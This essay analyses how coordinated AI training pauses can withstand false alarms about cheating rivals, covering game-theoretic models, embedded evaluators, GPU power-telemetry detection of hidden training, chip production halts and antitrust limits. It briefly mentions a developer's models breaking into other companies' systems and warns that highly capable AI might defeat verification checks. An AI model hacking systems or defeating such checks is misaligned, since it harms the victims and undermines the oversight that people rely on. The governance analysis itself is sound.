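A round here is the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes three weeks, about as long as OpenAI took to announce its October restart, 11 rounds last almost eight months and a six-week pause contains two rounds.

The formula also assumes that rivals can still punish a cheat. If secret training produced a lead that rivals could never close, they would gain little by resuming their own training. A developer that waited for a second bad signal might then lose the race, whereas a Harvard subject who waited lost a few points. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models AI races and gives a similar result. When a developer can win the race soon, those who ignore safety precautions are bound to win it, which harms everyone else.

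Uncertainty about a rival's capability can have a different effect from uncertainty about whether it is cheating. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If two teams care only about winning and both know that one leads by 0.3 in capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could overtake a leader that chose more. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

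If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster averages 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities. It is zero when neither team knows even its own, because a slightly better chance of winning is then not worth what a team loses by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information about capabilities increases the danger. The teams decide only once, so the model leaves out reciprocity and cannot show what happens when they learn whether a rival is keeping a promise. It does suggest that a report like METR's, which shows rivals how fast a developer is progressing, could encourage them to hurry even if it also reassured them about the developer's conduct.

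False alarms become more frequent as the number of developers grows. A developer that watches four honest rivals, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm per round, sees at least one alarm in 34 percent of rounds. If it responds by resuming training, it punishes all four, like a firm that starts a price war. The developers are also unequal. A company that is far behind has more to gain from cheating and can do less to punish a leader, while a leader with a secure advantage can safely ignore doubtful evidence.

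Companies also have fewer chances to learn than the New York students, who could apply lessons from one game to the next. Developers are playing a single game whose payoffs keep changing, since a lead may become more valuable as models get better at building their successors. A response that was sensible last year may be too harsh or too mild now. If company negotiators resemble the group representatives in the experiment by Reinders Folmer and colleagues, they will also be quicker than individuals to suspect bad intentions.

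### Why it could do less

Some of the companies' reasons for pausing did not depend on their rivals. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems has its own reasons to stop and repair its defenses, including legal liability and the risk of another break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed all the pauses of 2026 to their own safety or security needs. To the extent that those needs were the reason, a false report that a rival was still training would not have been grounds to end the pauses. Such a report is a greater threat to a long pause meant to give society time to prepare, because the company that pauses bears the losses while everyone shares the benefit.

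Developers can also respond in smaller steps than laboratory subjects, who could only cooperate or defect. A company that doubts a rival could restart one training run and keep the riskiest ones on hold, so a false alarm need not end all restraint. Unlike the Harvard subjects, it can also investigate before it responds, by questioning the rival, consulting evaluators and having lawyers and engineers challenge its first impression.

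Governments can help too, because companies can give them information that they would not give each other. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. An official who heard from several developers could tell one of them that its suspicion of a rival was unfounded without revealing the rival's secrets. But a government that wants its own country's companies to win has a motive to overlook their violations, and foreign developers may discount its assurances.

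## Better verification or more tolerance for AI pauses

Developers who don't want a false alarm to end a joint pause can improve their evidence or react less strongly to it. The quality of the evidence determines how much tolerance is safe, so they can't choose one without considering the other.

### What each response is worth

The formula for the loss from false alarms allows a comparison. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two developers pause together, and a round of secret training gains a developer half of what a round of the joint pause is worth, so g is 0.5. An alarm sounds with probability d = 0.40 if one of them is training and f = 0.10 if neither is. Even with the mildest punishment that deters cheating, false alarms then destroy about 17 percent of the value of the pause:

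g·f/(d − f) = 0.5 × 0.10/0.30 ≈ 0.17

The table compares this starting point with two improvements in the evidence. The three middle columns assume a continuation probability δ of 0.9. The last column gives the shortest average game length at which ending the pause at every alarm would deter cheating.

| Evidence | Payoff if every alarm ends the pause | Share of alarms that must end it | Payoff with that share | Rounds needed |
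|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: d = 0.40, f = 0.10 | 0.53 | 22% | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| Better detection: d = 0.80, f = 0.10 | 0.53 | 9% | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Fewer false alarms: d = 0.40, f = 0.02 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.97 | 2.4 |

At the starting point, letting about four in five alarms pass raises the payoff from 0.53 to 0.83 and still deters cheating. Better detection doesn't help honest developers who end the pause at every alarm, because they get as many false alarms as before. It helps only if developers use it to let more alarms pass, which cuts the loss to 0.07. Reducing false alarms cuts the loss further, to 0.03, and also helps developers who end the pause at every alarm.

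The comparison changes if future rounds matter little. When δ is 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average, and even ending the pause at every alarm doesn't deter cheating, either at the starting point or with fewer false alarms. Only better detection sustains the pause, and even then about 77 percent of alarms have to end it. Tolerance therefore protects cooperation from false alarms only if detection is already good enough to deter cheating. Otherwise, ignoring alarms makes cheating even more attractive.

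Developers could also reduce the temptation to cheat. With the original evidence, halving g to 0.25 cuts the loss to 0.08 and the number of rounds needed to 1.9, so the pause would hold when δ is 0.5.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Among verification proposals, companies have gone furthest with letting outsiders work inside them. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. His next two steps were limits on the pace of AI progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries,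 and coordination with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) legally requiring embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier.

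Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators start with less access and need the company's approval to publish.

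OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

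These arrangements were not designed mainly to verify a pause. OpenAI's first assessments focus on how its models behave and how well its safeguards work. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it might notice if that run stopped or restarted. But an evaluator assigned to one run may never hear of another. Embedded evaluators have no measured error rates to put into the formula. Their false alarm probability may be low because they can ask about anything that looks suspicious, but their detection rate depends on what the company lets them see.

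Slow reporting is another weakness. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A report published months after a breach does little to protect a six-week pause. A weekly statement on whether a named training run is still stopped would reveal much less than a full report. It would also have prevented the false impression that OpenAI's September pause lasted until late October.

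### Declarations and checks on chips

Developers could also declare their large training runs and let inspectors compare the declarations with what their chips are doing. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, outlines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. A numerical threshold would also settle some disputes about what counts as a pause.

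Inspectors need some way to tell what a chip is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 overview, describes meters built into chips that would count how much computing each one does. Other checks look for the physical traces of training:

- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single GPU, the type of chip most used for AI. They distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy.
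- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used built-in readings such as power and temperature from nine types of GPU. They detected 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one GPU's current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The check wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of five-second windows when the GPU was generating text and 0.1 percent when it was idle.

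Kimpson's monitor sounded an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates and the invented temptation of 0.5, false alarms would reduce the value of a pause by less than 2 percent. However, these rates apply to one monitored chip, not a whole company. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run keeps many chips busy at once.

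Measuring a whole data center's power is less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested several kinds of work other than training whose power use rose and fell in a similar rhythm. Its detection rules classified this work as training in at least 97 percent of traces. At a data center that does such work, a power meter alone could deter cheating no better than release dates can.

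A cheat can also try to disguise training or move it to chips that nobody watches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the chance of detecting a violation at roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it, because a rational cheat would choose to evade that check. If inspectors caught 99 percent of training on registered chips but only 40 percent on hidden ones, d would be about 0.40, as in the starting point above. Little is known about how well inspectors could find hidden facilities. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the claim that they could detect one with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip, rests on a single analysis. It is unclear whether they could detect smaller facilities.

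Some of the tools will also take years to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that new chips take years to design and longer still to replace old ones. Its speculative category of proposals includes chips with built-in limits on how many can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists mechanisms that need early research to work later, and warns that it may be very hard to build checks that highly capable AI cannot defeat. A pause that began soon would have to rely mainly on company records, evaluators and sensors attached to existing chips.

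### Halting the production of training chips

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in Mint for what they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved models. As the new chips replaced the existing stock, the capacity to train would shrink. The professors believe the pause could last a decade or more, and they would let internationally governed sites keep using training chips for declared research.

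The proposal relies on the small number of suppliers. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German company. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking chips already sold.

A halt in production could improve detection and reduce the temptation to cheat. The professors estimate that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If inspectors had even a 10 percent chance of noticing such a project each month, independent of other months, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year. A cheater would also gain little from any single month of training.

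None of this helps much with a pause of a few weeks, because developers can keep training on the chips they already have. The professors acknowledge that even a long pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips. They also warn that it could turn the developers of approved models into privileged monopolists.

### How much doubt to accept

No inspection system removes all doubt, so governments must decide how much they can accept. War on the Rocks compares this decision with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert.

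If a hypothetical 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, a secret test would have a 6 percent chance of inspection under the Soviet offer and a 14 percent chance under the American one. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive checks. An AI agreement might similarly cover pretraining in large data centers and leave out smaller reinforcement learning runs.

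More inspections would have reduced doubt but would also have created more opportunities for spying. AI monitoring involves the same tradeoff. Inspectors who check the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power or which data centers do military work. The article therefore proposes that monitoring reveal only whether a country is complying, and that the country be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept. Whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture, according to the article.

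The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar fear, that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That ban would protect secrets, but it would also prevent a single trusted evaluator from telling each company whether the other was still pausing.

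### Rules for responding to a suspicion

Even with better evidence, developers have to decide what to do after an alarm. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how to respond to a violation and how to make that response deter violations. A tolerant developer could commit to four rules.

Before reacting to a suspected violation, a developer could send its evidence to the rival and allow a week for a reply, backed by records that an evaluator can check. The experiments on intentions suggest why checking matters. At the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio, cooperation rose when players could see what their partner had meant to do, but not when the partner could only tell them. The Konstanz results also favor regular talks over a single one at the start. But none of these experiments let players investigate a suspicion before responding.

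**Developers could require repeated or independent evidence before reacting.** If they react only when two independent sources both raise an alarm, the loss from false alarms falls from 17 to 3 percent at the invented detection rate of 0.40, but the game has to last 4.4 rounds on average instead of 3. At a detection rate of 0.80, the loss falls below 1 percent and 1.8 rounds are still enough. The Harvard results support waiting for a second bad signal when cooperation is valuable enough, although those subjects risked only a few points by waiting. The sources must be independent. In Sydney, voting did not protect contributors when all the voters had seen the same false record, and two newspapers repeating the same leak would not protect developers either. Developers would also need to keep a running count of isolated alarms so that a rival could not exploit their patience.

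A developer might **respond in proportion**, for example by restarting one training run instead of all of them. The evidence for this rule is mixed. In the coin experiment, accidents damaged cooperation with the strict partner but not with the generous one, which suggests responding slightly less than in proportion. But a response can also be too mild to deter cheating, as standard punishment was in Sydney. In the invented example, a developer has to lose as much as g/(d − f), or about 1.7 rounds of the joint pause, from each alarm. Better detection reduces this to 0.7 rounds, so responses can be milder.

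The developer could announce in advance that it will pause again on a fixed date or once an evaluator confirms that the rival has stopped training. The Harvard results support this rule, since tit-for-tat earned more than grim when cooperation was valuable enough. But in the laboratory, returning to cooperation restored the original game, whereas a developer that has trained for two months keeps what it gained. It might have to stay paused while its rival catches up, much as a contrite player accepts retaliation. The experiments did not test such a rule where one side had a lasting lead.

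### Whether a pause should wait for verification

Some researchers want to build verification tools before anyone commits to a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms. They recommend that the United States speed up work on verification and require companies to disclose more, so that governments can act if automated AI research becomes dangerous. The calculation supports their approach where detection is too weak to deter cheating.

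Waiting for better verification can also make a pause less useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the risk a developer runs during a pause and the risk it avoids afterward. In one scenario, an immediate 12-month pause adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the pause and avoids 0.201 later. The benefit shrinks if the pause starts later, because the developer then has a more dangerous AI model during the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 adds more risk than it avoids. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but they suggest that even a perfectly verified pause could come too late to reduce risk.

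An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

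If this is right, false alarms about China need not end an American slowdown, because the slowdown would not depend on Chinese restraint. But the estimates rely on limited evidence about how much Chinese developers gain from copying. ChinaTalk also points out that delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The argument does not apply to competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too close for either to be sure of keeping a lead.

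Others reject a slowdown altogether. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump opposed one because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. A pause could also be harmful if unused chips piled up, because developers could then advance very quickly once it ended. Amodei himself considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

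Verification alone cannot settle this disagreement. The formula assumes that both sides value a joint pause more than a race. A government that prefers the race has no reason to keep a pause going, however accurate the evidence is.

### The antitrust limits on coordination

American companies that agreed on a pause could also violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the court saw no purpose beyond that restriction, the agreement would be illegal in itself, and a safety argument would be unlikely to change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

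According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Amodei acknowledges this legal risk and suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers.

Embedded evaluators avoid this difficulty because each company can admit them without consulting its competitors. Shared rules for punishing a breach are harder to defend. An agreement that specified which evidence ends a pause, how long the response lasts and when restraint resumes would resemble the cartel in Green and Porter's model. A company could instead publish its own rules for responding to a suspected breach. This seems less risky because the act prohibits agreements. Rivals would still learn what evidence could clear them and how to end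 a dispute. But they could adopt different rules, and in repeated games two methods of repairing cooperation can fail when they do not match.
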